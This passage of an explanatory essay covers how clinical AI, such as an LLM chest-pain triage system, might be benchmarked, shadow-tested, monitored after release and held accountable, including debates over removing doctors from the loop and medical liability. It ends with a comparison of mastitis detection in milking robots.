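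The test also has to resemble the job. A nurse who reviews 50 conversations a day would see a missed emergency about once every 200 working days. In a test where every fifth conversation contains one, the same nurse will be watching for them. It would be better to add the test cases to ordinary shifts, a few at a time, with the same screen and the same few minutes the nurses normally have.

When an AI hands a case to a doctor, too much or too little detail on the screen can cause the doctor to miss a problem. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call for studies of how AI should make this handoff, including how many possible diagnoses to list and whether bullet points work better than a short summary.

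They also point out that having the AI work alone and refer difficult cases depends on the AI recognising its own limits. It is much worse at this than at passing medical exams. They compare the person in charge to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. If the LLM is confidently wrong, it doesn't refer the case, so the nurse never reviews it. A hazard table that listed "LLM refers uncertain cases" and "nurse reviews referred cases" as two controls and multiplied their effects would therefore overstate the protection they give.

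Clinicians also object to being listed as a control. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A company that relies on nurses to catch its product's errors should at least have to show that nurses can catch them.

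### Who bears the errors

A hazard analysis adds up harm across all patients, so a system can pass even if most of the harm falls on one group. Suppose the LLM misses 10 of 1,000 emergencies, three among the 900 patients who speak the clinic's language fluently and seven among the other 100. The miss rate is 1% overall, but 0.3% for the fluent speakers and 7% for the other patients.

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) gives six principles: autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity, and sustainability. Few people would object to these, so they resolve few disagreements by themselves. The organisation's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include LLMs that also handle images or sound, is more concrete. It recommends that independent auditors assess widely used systems after release and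 publish the results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

In *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, turned similar aims into a procedure for developers who wanted access to a planned NHS database of medical images. The developers first write down who could benefit from their system and who could be harmed. They then discuss those answers with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A committee uses the revised assessment to decide whether to give them access to the images. Afterwards the assessment goes online, and the developers update it as the system changes.

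The best feature of this method is that the committee controls data the developers want. Clinics buying a finished product have no data to withhold, but they could refuse to sign the contract until the developer completes an assessment.

Patients might raise problems with the chest pain system that engineers would miss. Cocaine can cause a heart attack, but somebody texting from a phone they share with their family may not admit to using the drug. Women, older people and people with diabetes are also more likely to have a heart attack without the classic crushing pain. The fixed rule in the hazard table would therefore protect them less than it protects middle-aged men, so the developer should add other symptoms to the rule.

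Consent is hard to obtain because a person with chest pain isn't going to read terms and conditions. The first message can still make clear that the patient is texting with software and can ask for a nurse, but that option is of little use if the nurse's phone line has a 40-minute wait. Privacy depends on less visible arrangements, such as whether the company supplying the LLM keeps the conversations or trains new models on them.

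The hardest ethical question is whether to offer a system to people with no other care. They may gain the most, because their alternative is to guess, but they also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because nobody will follow up the next day. The fair comparison is with the care these patients get now, not with an ideal clinic. It could be reasonable to offer them a system slightly worse than a nurse, but not to use their situation to justify replacing the nurses whom other patients already have.

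### The FDA's ten benchmarks

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, which also contains its risk grid, proposes two stages of testing before release. Benchmarking puts a large number of test cases through the device without involving patients. Clinical confirmation then checks it under more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements in four groups:

| Group | What the elements cover | A test for the chest pain system |
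|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within its task; admitting uncertainty and deferring | The patient mentions pain in the jaw only in the sixth message |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | The patient takes "a blood thinner" but can't name it |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers; performance across groups of patients | The same symptoms arrive in different words, dialects and orders |
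| Agentic conduct | Planning, handling tool errors, and stopping for human approval | The ambulance booking system returns an error |

Developers would choose the elements that suit the device, so this system could probably skip most of the calculation tests. The safety tests would penalise too much caution as well as too little, so a system couldn't get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital or refusing to answer anything.

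The FDA would want developers to test the finished product, not just the LLM inside it. This is sensible because an LLM that does well on medical exams can still fail once a developer adds instructions, a search tool and a summary screen.

Published test questions may be in an LLM's training data, so a high score could reflect memorization. The clinics would need new cases that the LLM's developer has never seen, and someone to grade thousands of free-text answers. According to Innolitics, the FDA seems open to using another LLM as the grader if it is independent of both the device's sponsor and the model's developer. That would save a lot of money. But in the first Penda study, the benefit looked larger when an LLM graded the answers than when physicians did, so clinicians should regrade a sample.

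Testers also have to choose a pass mark. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The comparison could involve the device alone or a clinician using it, depending on the intended use. If the chest pain system sends patients home by itself, testing it with a nurse would be misleading.

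Lenz objects that a device's pass marks should come from its design requirements, and that the FDA's paper never explains how to write those for a device whose output varies. The hazard analysis can supply at least one such requirement. With a risk limit of 1 in 500,000 patients, the LLM on its own must miss no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The standard "as good as a median nurse" might be stricter or looser, and the clinics would have to measure how often their nurses miss emergencies to find out.

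### From old records to new patients

The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go on. For the chest pain system, they would work like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the LLM reads transcripts of old calls to the nurses. This is quick, and the researchers already know which patients had heart attacks.
2. In a shadow deployment, the LLM runs on live cases, but its outputs stay hidden from those who give care.
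3. With standardised patients, trained actors text the LLM and follow a script.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the LLM handled real cases, with or without knowing whose answers they are reading.
5. In a prospective study, new patients use the LLM and researchers follow what happens to them. The strongest version assigns patients at random to the LLM or a nurse.

The agency may not ask for a prospective study of every device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants it to give examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough.

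A shadow deployment works well for software that reads images, because the software gets the same image whether or not anyone sees its answer. It is a weaker test of a chatbot, which can't ask the patient anything while it stays hidden and has to work from the nurse's questions. The clinics would learn how well it interprets a nurse's interview but not how well it conducts its own. Actors playing patients can test the chatbot's interviewing, but they aren't actually ill.

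*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow deployment of an AI that predicted which babies with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The AI's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen baby with an obstruction a higher score than a randomly chosen baby without one. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than a coin toss.

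The babies' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more groups of new patients. The clinicians never saw the useless predictions, so the failure didn't affect anyone's care. The badly set cutoff at the London mammography services was found the same way.

Shadow deployments can also be large enough to measure rare errors. The year-long test of Annalise at five NHS sites covered enough chest X-rays to estimate that the software missed significant findings in between about 0.17% and 0.35% of those it classified as normal. If a test of 1,000 such X-rays had found two misses, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%.

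### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's record software, which many American hospitals use, included a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developer built it.

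Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 when tested on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

At the cutoff the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709). It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, nearly one in five, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Clinicians had often already recognised the sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 patients it flagged.

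Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital needs to do before using it. But moving the cutoff doesn't change the AUC. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients can improve the AUC, and Epic later began to recommend that. Part of the gap may also arise because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. This difference doesn't help the hospitals much, because they bought the model to find patients whom doctors would recognise as having sepsis.

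A shadow deployment of a few months at each hospital could have revealed most of this before any nurse received an alert. The clinics with the chest pain system should likewise run their own test, because the developer's results justify one but can't replace it.

### How many patients it takes

Common errors show up quickly. If the LLM needlessly sends a fifth of patients to hospital, the clinics will know within days, but missed emergencies are much harder to count.

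By the rule of three, the clinics need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error to say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Those 3,000 cases all have to be emergencies, because the LLM can't miss a heart attack in a patient who only has heartburn. If 1% of patients have an emergency, the clinics need 3,000 / 0.01 = 300,000 patients. At 500 a day, that takes 600 days.

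A developer could reduce the test to 3,000 patients by promising fewer than one missed emergency per 1,000 patients, rather than per 1,000 emergencies. But only about 30 of those patients would have emergencies. At that rate, a system that missed one emergency in ten would miss about one per 1,000 patients, so the promise would be nearly worthless.

The figure of 300,000 patients is a minimum, because the rule applies only if the LLM misses no emergencies. With one miss, the clinics would need about 4,700 emergencies to support the same claim, and with two misses about 6,300. Even if the LLM's true miss rate were 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, it would have only a 22% chance of missing none of 3,000 emergencies.

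The cheapest shortcut is to collect 3,000 confirmed emergencies from old records instead of waiting for new ones. The clinics should do this, but it tests the LLM only on nurses' interviews and on emergencies that somebody eventually diagnosed. Rewording 300 cases ten times each doesn't work either, because it tests whether the LLM's answers are consistent. If the LLM doesn't recognise a torn aorta, ten versions of the same patient add little information.

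The clinics also have to find out what happened to the patients the LLM told to wait. Some will have gone to a hospital elsewhere, and a few may have died at home. If researchers can't trace them, the LLM may appear safe only because nobody heard about the cases it missed.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

The LLM's supplier will probably have replaced the model by the time the 600 days are over, so the results will apply to a discontinued product. This is the best argument for accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an idea the FDA raises in its discussion paper.

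Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring the FDA is considering. Developers could rerun the benchmarks at intervals, clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could check for drift in the patients, the data or the model. Each would catch different failures. Rerunning the benchmarks on the chest pain system would show that a new model could no longer recognise a blood clot, but not that the LLM's questions no longer covered clots, which a clinician reading real conversations might notice.

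Innolitics strongly favours exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring covers the patients who use the product. The firm has lobbied for this since 2024 and sells services to the companies that would benefit. But it is right that no developer could establish the rate of very rare errors before release.

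The objection to monitoring after deployment is that it finds errors by counting patients who have already been harmed. The company also gets its product on the market immediately, while patients have to trust that the monitoring will happen and that somebody will act on it.

Trust in monitoring after release may be misplaced. In RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, one group complains that earlier draft guidance encouraged this monitoring without requiring it. Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, now opposes universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed argues that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms and that duplicating them could undermine safety. It may be right that one set of rules won't suit every device. But if a company wants to release a product with less evidence because it will be monitored afterward, that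 monitoring must be required.

Goodman and Morgan add that independent researchers can study these products only if companies choose to share their data, and that without such research, careful review may not happen until patients come to harm. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange. Its device centre accepted the principle in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to apply it, and some of the monitoring might require new legal powers.

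### What should send cases back to a person

Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result changes what happens to the next one. The FDA was still asking in September 2025 what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). For the chest pain system, the clinics could agree on triggers like these before release:

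| Signal | When nurses take over triage |
|---|---|
| Supplier changes the LLM | At once, until the new version passes the benchmarks |
| Nightly run of fixed test cases | The LLM fails the same emergency case twice in a row |
| Share of patients told to wait | It leaves the range seen in the shadow deployment |
| Clinicians' review of random conversations | They find advice that could have killed someone |
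| Follow-up of patients told to wait | Two missed emergencies within 60 days |

The nightly test needs two failures because an LLM can give different answers to the same question, so one odd answer may mean little. The first trigger depends on knowing that the model has changed, but the supplier may not announce a change. Covington notes that the FDA is asking about contracts and technical controls that would let device makers detect such updates. The agency has also asked whether AI could do some of the monitoring. An AI monitor could read every conversation instead of a sample, but it may overlook the same symptoms as the model it monitors if both run on similar LLMs.

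The last trigger is the most direct and the slowest. The clinics would see about 300 emergencies in 60 days. If the LLM misses 1 in 1,000, there is about a 4% chance that it would miss two or more in that time and set off a false alarm. If it has deteriorated to 1 in 100, the trigger would go off within 60 days about 80% of the time. By the end of the 60 days, the LLM would probably have missed about three emergencies, and about 20% of the time the clinics still wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

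The FDA's exchange is therefore reasonable for needless hospital trips, which are frequent and mostly reversible, so the clinics can learn about them after release and correct the system within weeks. It is not reasonable for missed heart attacks, which are rare and often irreversible, because the clinics would discover them too late to help those patients.

The clinics could therefore start by letting the LLM send patients to hospital but not tell anyone to wait. It would interview every patient and call an ambulance when it identified an emergency, and a nurse would phone all the others. This would save the nurses little time at first, but it would test the LLM on its own interviews with real patients. Follow-up would show which emergencies it would have missed working alone.

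## Whether a person must decide even when the AI is more accurate

In the chest pain example, only nurses can tell someone to wait, because nobody has shown that the LLM can make that decision safely. Suppose the clinics find that the LLM misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do. One side in a dispute that began in 2026 would stop the nurses from checking the LLM's answers, because their checks would probably make the results worse. The other side would keep a person in charge, partly because it doubts the evidence and partly for reasons that don't depend on accuracy.

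### The case for AI alone

The best-known argument for removing the clinician is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with University of Pennsylvania research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They say that generative AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who corrects its answers is likely to make care worse. They forecast that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

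Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) list the comparisons behind the claim. Some are very lopsided:

| Comparison | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a simulated patient's complaint (AMIE, favourable ratings) | 97% | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment in simulated visits (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Putting the right diagnosis first in complex cases (ChatGPT o3) | 60% | 15.9% |
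| Median time to reach the best insulin dose (voice assistant) | 15 days | more than 56 days |

The last row comes from the trial with 32 patients. The physicians in the third row read only 302 of the 377 cases that o3 read.

The essay argues that doctors reduce the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them, citing the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies. Both report averages, and in some of the clinical studies, the clinician and AI together outperformed either alone. The essay also cites algorithm aversion, which appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. Finally, it notes that by 2017 chess computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while diagnostic software may lack something that the doctor can see in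 the patient.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who catches half of its errors would have to overturn fewer than one in 2,000 of its right answers to reduce the total number of errors, which is close to impossible. Emanuel's arithmetic is sound for an AI that accurate, but MIRA was right in 87.8% of its cases. At that accuracy, the same doctor could overturn about one right answer in 14 before the total number of errors rose.

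He and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that LLMs can be unpredictable when researchers try to make them fail. They dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This seems fair because, although GPT-4 and o3 are also out of date, newer models would presumably do better, so the age of the evidence weakens the negative studies more than the positive ones.

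The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed doctors. Yet regulators have let AI work alone on some radiology scans. ChestLink can do so because it passes the other X-rays on to radiologists and doesn't have to outperform them on those.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if AI works alone. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a reason to check all such essays, including this one, more carefully.

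### Replies about the evidence

The essay is partly an answer to a book by Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The book predicts that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors once somebody has assembled the facts of a case, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, since they often don't know which ones matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary.

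In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's illness. One of them turned "the worst headache of my life" into a "bad headache", a mistake the actual patient would be less likely to make. Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who saw the patients and had access to the AI's advice. This is much stronger evidence than another simulation, although the study compared recommendations rather than patients' outcomes.

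A reader's comment under Prasad's post challenges the finding that doctors add nothing. In most of these studies, an expert has already checked and edited the case, so the doctor has no false information to correct. Real records contain many errors, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. A doctor who adds nothing in an experiment might still be useful in a clinic by noticing that the record is wrong.

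*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals. Researchers who study these attempts measure structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what the staff do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). They learned that a hospital can improve a measured process without its patients doing any better. Most of the studies in the *JAMA* essay measure processes, such as choosing tests or following guidelines. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes and plans without a measurable benefit to patients, although a small benefit remains possible.

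Ranji's argument applies equally to human oversight. Having a doctor sign off on an AI's diagnosis is also a process, and hospitals adopt it because it sounds safe. If a hospital demands evidence from patients before it lets AI work alone, it should want the same kind of evidence that the doctor's signature helps patients.

### What the doctors' associations want

The American Medical Association (AMA) released *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) in the same week as the essay. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and training the next generation. The AMA says the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and expects doctors to help define which tasks technology can safely take on. That leaves plenty of room for the kind of delegation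 Emanuel wants, but the framework gives no test for choosing which tasks to delegate.

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, as saying more bluntly that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the answer, because it represents the doctors whose work AI would take over.

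The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, has a more specific rule. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) gives the ACP's view that AI should support doctors' decisions without replacing them. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), a newer ACP paper allows some exceptions, but says autonomous AI should be rare, handle only simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow a clinician to step in. The ACP approved the newer paper in April, so it isn't a reply to the essay.

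The ACP's rule might allow AI to renew common prescriptions on its own, as in Utah, but would not allow it to diagnose emergency patients that way. The rule is sensible while there is little evidence, but it applies however accurate the AI is. Even if software became much better than doctors at recognising strokes, the rule would stop it from working alone, although its better accuracy could save many lives.

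### Answering for the decision

Better studies could settle most of these disagreements, but one argument for human decisions doesn't depend on accuracy. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made it in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they say deciding what to do next is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. They argue that someone has to answer for that choice, and that AI can't because it has nothing to lose if the patient comes to harm.

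Consider an 84-year-old woman with severe heart failure whose scan shows a spot on her lung. The AI puts the chance of cancer at 70%, and the guideline recommends a biopsy. The biopsy could collapse her lung, and she has already said that she would refuse surgery and chemotherapy. Leaving the spot alone may well be the better choice for her. Her wishes make a difference to some of the decisions in her case but not to others:

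| Decision | Does it depend on what she wants? | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the spot is cancer | No | The person responsible for the AI |
| What risk of cancer normally justifies a biopsy | No, but it depends on what patients in general value | Whoever sets the cutoff |
| Whether she should have a biopsy | Yes | Her doctor, together with her |
| Whether to treat a confirmed cancer | Yes | Her doctor, together with her |

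Parsons and Rodman's argument is strong for the last two rows. For the first row, it supports having a named person who chose the system, knows its weaknesses and can withdraw it. It doesn't support having a clinician approve every diagnosis, because whether the spot is cancer doesn't depend on what the woman wants, so the best answer is the most accurate one.

Diagnosis and treatment aren't always clearly separate. A "normal" mammogram result is also a decision to stop looking, and a dementia diagnosis can change someone's life even if no treatment follows. Some people would rather not know, so a doctor should discuss with the patient whether to run such a test, but that doesn't mean the doctor must also approve the result.

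Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a radiologist who approves a scan every 20 seconds doesn't own the diagnoses. A rule that requires a doctor to approve every report wouldn't meet the standard unless it also gave doctors time to think.

Having a stake can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order the biopsy for self-protection even when the patient would be better off without it. Accountability can also lead to deaths if it relies on a review that adds errors. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor's review led to 39 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000. A hospital would find it hard to justify those errors to the patients on the grounds that someone had to be responsible for the diagnosis.

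### One missed tumour and three lawsuits

Suppose a man in England has a chest X-ray for a cough. The X-ray shows a small lung tumour but is reported as normal. Eight months later, the cancer has spread. Who he can sue depends on how the mistake happened.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English law makes doctors liable for unreasonable choices rather than wrong ones. Under the 1957 *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis. A patient who sues must also show that the mistake probably caused their harm, which in a cancer case could mean proving that earlier treatment would have stopped the cancer from spreading.

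**The radiologist followed the AI.** If the software called the X-ray normal and the radiologist agreed, the man could sue the radiologist or the hospital that employs them. The radiologist might answer that competent colleagues rely on the same software, but this defence is weak if most radiologists would have seen the tumour, because looking for it was the radiologist's job. The man could also sue the manufacturer, but one missed tumour is weak evidence that the software is defective if the manufacturer disclosed that it misses some.

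If a radiologist dismisses an AI warning about a tumour that turns out to be real, the hospital's records will contain the correct answer. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require the use of superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz thinks better statistics alone shouldn't create a duty to follow AI, and that the duty should apply only if an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. On that view, a radiologist who saw only an unexplained score would have a better defence than one who ignored a circle drawn around the tumour. A written reason for the override would also help, because courts expect an explanation when a doctor departs from established guidance.

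A court would look at what the radiologist did whether they agreed with faulty software or overruled correct software. But it is easier to share the blame for agreeing, because the radiologist can point to the hospital that chose the software and to colleagues who did the same. Like the endocrinologist with the thyroid cyst, the radiologist therefore has a reason to accept an answer they doubt.

If the software cleared the X-ray without a radiologist, a court has no radiologist's judgement to examine. *Malpractice by the Autonomous AI Physician* argues that claims against people and claims about products may both fail in such cases. It proposes assigning liability according to who controlled the harmful output, which could be the developer, the hospital, an individual clinician or even the AI. An AI has no money, so suing it would help the patient only if somebody had to insure it, as Doctronic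 has done for its system in Utah.

The gap is probably smaller when a hospital is involved, because people there decided to buy the software and let it work alone. The law firm Marks & Clerk suggests that people who buy a tool for a hospital owe patients some duty to assess it, understand it and keep monitoring it. The man could argue that the hospital should never have let the software clear X-rays of people with a persistent cough. Berz says the court may draw conclusions against a hospital or manufacturer that failed to keep records it controlled. The supplier may be in another country or bankrupt.

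### Responsibility without control

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for control that would make it fair to hold a person responsible. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics objected that a soldier who fires whenever a computer signals a target isn't really in control of the attack. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

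Approving every case is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A radiologist could have meaningful control over software that clears X-rays on its own if they chose its cutoff, excluded patients it handles badly, read a sample of its reports and could switch it off. Another radiologist might approve every image but lack meaningful control because they have no time to look and no way to learn why the software gave its answer. However, the first radiologist controls only the system as a whole, and can't correct the software's mistake about a particular patient whose X-ray they never see.

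Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the second radiologist. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little real control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In a forthcoming article that Bar-Ilan University describes, legal scholars ask whether the doctor in the loop supervises the AI or is "merely lending institutional legitimacy to an automated process".

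Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) gives an example from a conversation between Wachter and the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello. An AI has been right the last 20 times, so the doctor trusts it. Then it makes a mistake, and the patient sues the doctor. Mello asks whether this is fair. Twenty right answers are weak grounds for trust, since an AI that is wrong in one case out of 20 has about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. But the doctor can't be expected to work out the AI's error rate from their own patients. The hospital and the manufacturer have data from thousands of cases, and should tell the doctor how often the AI fails and for which patients.

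A court or hospital investigating such a mistake should ask whether the doctor had enough knowledge, time and authority to correct it. If the doctor lacked any of these, whoever set up the job that way is responsible. If the doctor were blamed anyway, a manufacturer could reduce its own liability just by adding an "approve" button.

### Choosing a doctor, or having none

Patients rarely choose which AI reads their scans, or whether one does. Since the *Montgomery* ruling in 2015, English law has required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, and to explain the alternatives. Most people would probably want to know that no doctor had looked at their X-ray, so there is a good case for hospitals telling them. The ACP also leans towards telling patients when AI is involved in their care. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical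 Practice* (2026), the ACP's paper cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI.

Telling patients how they will be diagnosed is of limited use if they can't choose an alternative. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours per 1,000 patients and gives a result the same day, while a radiologist misses 8 and takes three weeks. Some patients would still choose the radiologist, and they should be able to. Others would want the AI's answer without a doctor who might overrule it. Whyte's question about chest pain assumes that everyone would choose the doctor. If patients' wishes are the reason for keeping doctors in the loop, the wishes of patients who want the AI should count too.

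Many people have no access to a doctor. Rajiva Gupta, a physician near Delhi, warns in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that India must avoid AI-only care for those who can't afford anything else, a future Wachter calls "economy class". Gupta wants to automate low-risk administration first and add clinical tasks only after tests on Indian patients. If Emanuel is right, patients in economy class would get the more accurate diagnoses, but they would have no one to examine them, explain the options or notice that they never came back.

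Suppose 1,000 people in a rural district have a treatable illness, but only 200 of them can see a doctor. The doctors correctly diagnose 85% of those they see, or 170 people. An AI on a mobile phone reaches 700 people and correctly diagnoses 70% of them, or 490. The AI is less accurate than the doctors but correctly diagnoses almost three times as many people. If a doctor had to approve each diagnosis, and the district's doctors had no time to spare, most of that gain would disappear.

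But a correct diagnosis does little good without treatment. If only a third of the 490 can get the medicine they need, about 163 benefit, slightly fewer than the doctor's 170 if all of those are treated. The district would then gain more from a nurse with a supply of medicines than from a better AI.

Patients with no doctor are also the least likely to be able to sue, so an AI service for them has an even greater need for a named person who must investigate complaints and can shut it down. The ACP's condition that a clinician can step in is also worth keeping here, perhaps through a phone line for patients who are getting worse. The service could make it easier for a government to stop recruiting doctors for the district. To guard against that, the government could approve the AI for a fixed period and renew the approval only if more patients can see a clinician than before.

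## Missed illness and false alarms in livestock monitoring

Cows can't report a sore udder, and on a large farm nobody may look at them closely for hours. Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor animals continuously. Its alerts have to be good enough that farmers keep acting on them, because a sick cow goes without help whether the system misses her illness or the farmer ignores the alert.

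### From sensor to action

*Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) lists the main kinds of livestock monitoring equipment. Accelerometers on collars or tags record when an animal is standing, lying or eating. Cameras track how pigs and chickens move around a barn, and microphones pick up coughing. Other sensors sit in the milk line or the cow's stomach. Software looks for anomalies in the measurements, then alerts the farmer or triggers equipment.

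Most milking robots check for mastitis by measuring the milk's electrical conductivity. Mastitis damages the barrier between blood and milk, so sodium and chloride leak into the milk and raise its conductivity. Conductivity also varies with the milk's temperature and fat content, so no single reading is normal for every cow.

Manufacturers therefore look for differences between readings. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives the default settings for several milking robots. Lemmer-Fullwood's robot flags a cow if the conductivity in one quarter of her udder is at least 35% away from its ten-day average. GEA's compares the four quarters with one another and flags a difference of 30%. Lely's also uses falls in milk yield, changes in temperature and the number of immune cells in the milk. Comparing a cow with her own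 past works well for sudden illness, but if she has been ill for ten days, her average is already abnormal.

An alert puts a cow on a list, and somebody then has to find her in the barn, examine her and decide whether to treat her.

### Udder infection in milking robots

Bausewein and colleagues tested robots from four manufacturers on 114 Bavarian farms. Technicians visited each farm once, examined the cows' udders and first milk, and compared their findings with the robot's alerts. A cow counted as having clinical mastitis if her milk was visibly abnormal. Of the about 7,100 cows in the analysis, 239 (3.4%) had clinical mastitis.

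The last three columns of the table apply the results to a herd of 200 cows, about seven of them ill.

| Robot | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill cows missed | Healthy cows flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61.4% | 89.3% | 2.6 | 21 | 17% |
| GEA | 75.9% | 79.2% | 1.6 | 40 | 11% |
| Lely | 78.2% | 86.2% | 1.5 | 27 | 17% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 67.6% | 92.2% | 2.2 | 15 | 23% |

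The researchers call the sensitivity satisfactory and say all the robots except DeLaval's reached 80%. This is generous, since none of the four estimates is that high. They counted a robot as reaching 80% if its confidence interval extended that far, and Lemmer-Fullwood's ran from 50% to 82%. A robot tested on fewer sick cows passes more easily under that rule because its interval is wider. The study cites an estimate that milkers find about 80% of cases, so the robots probably do a little worse than an attentive milker.

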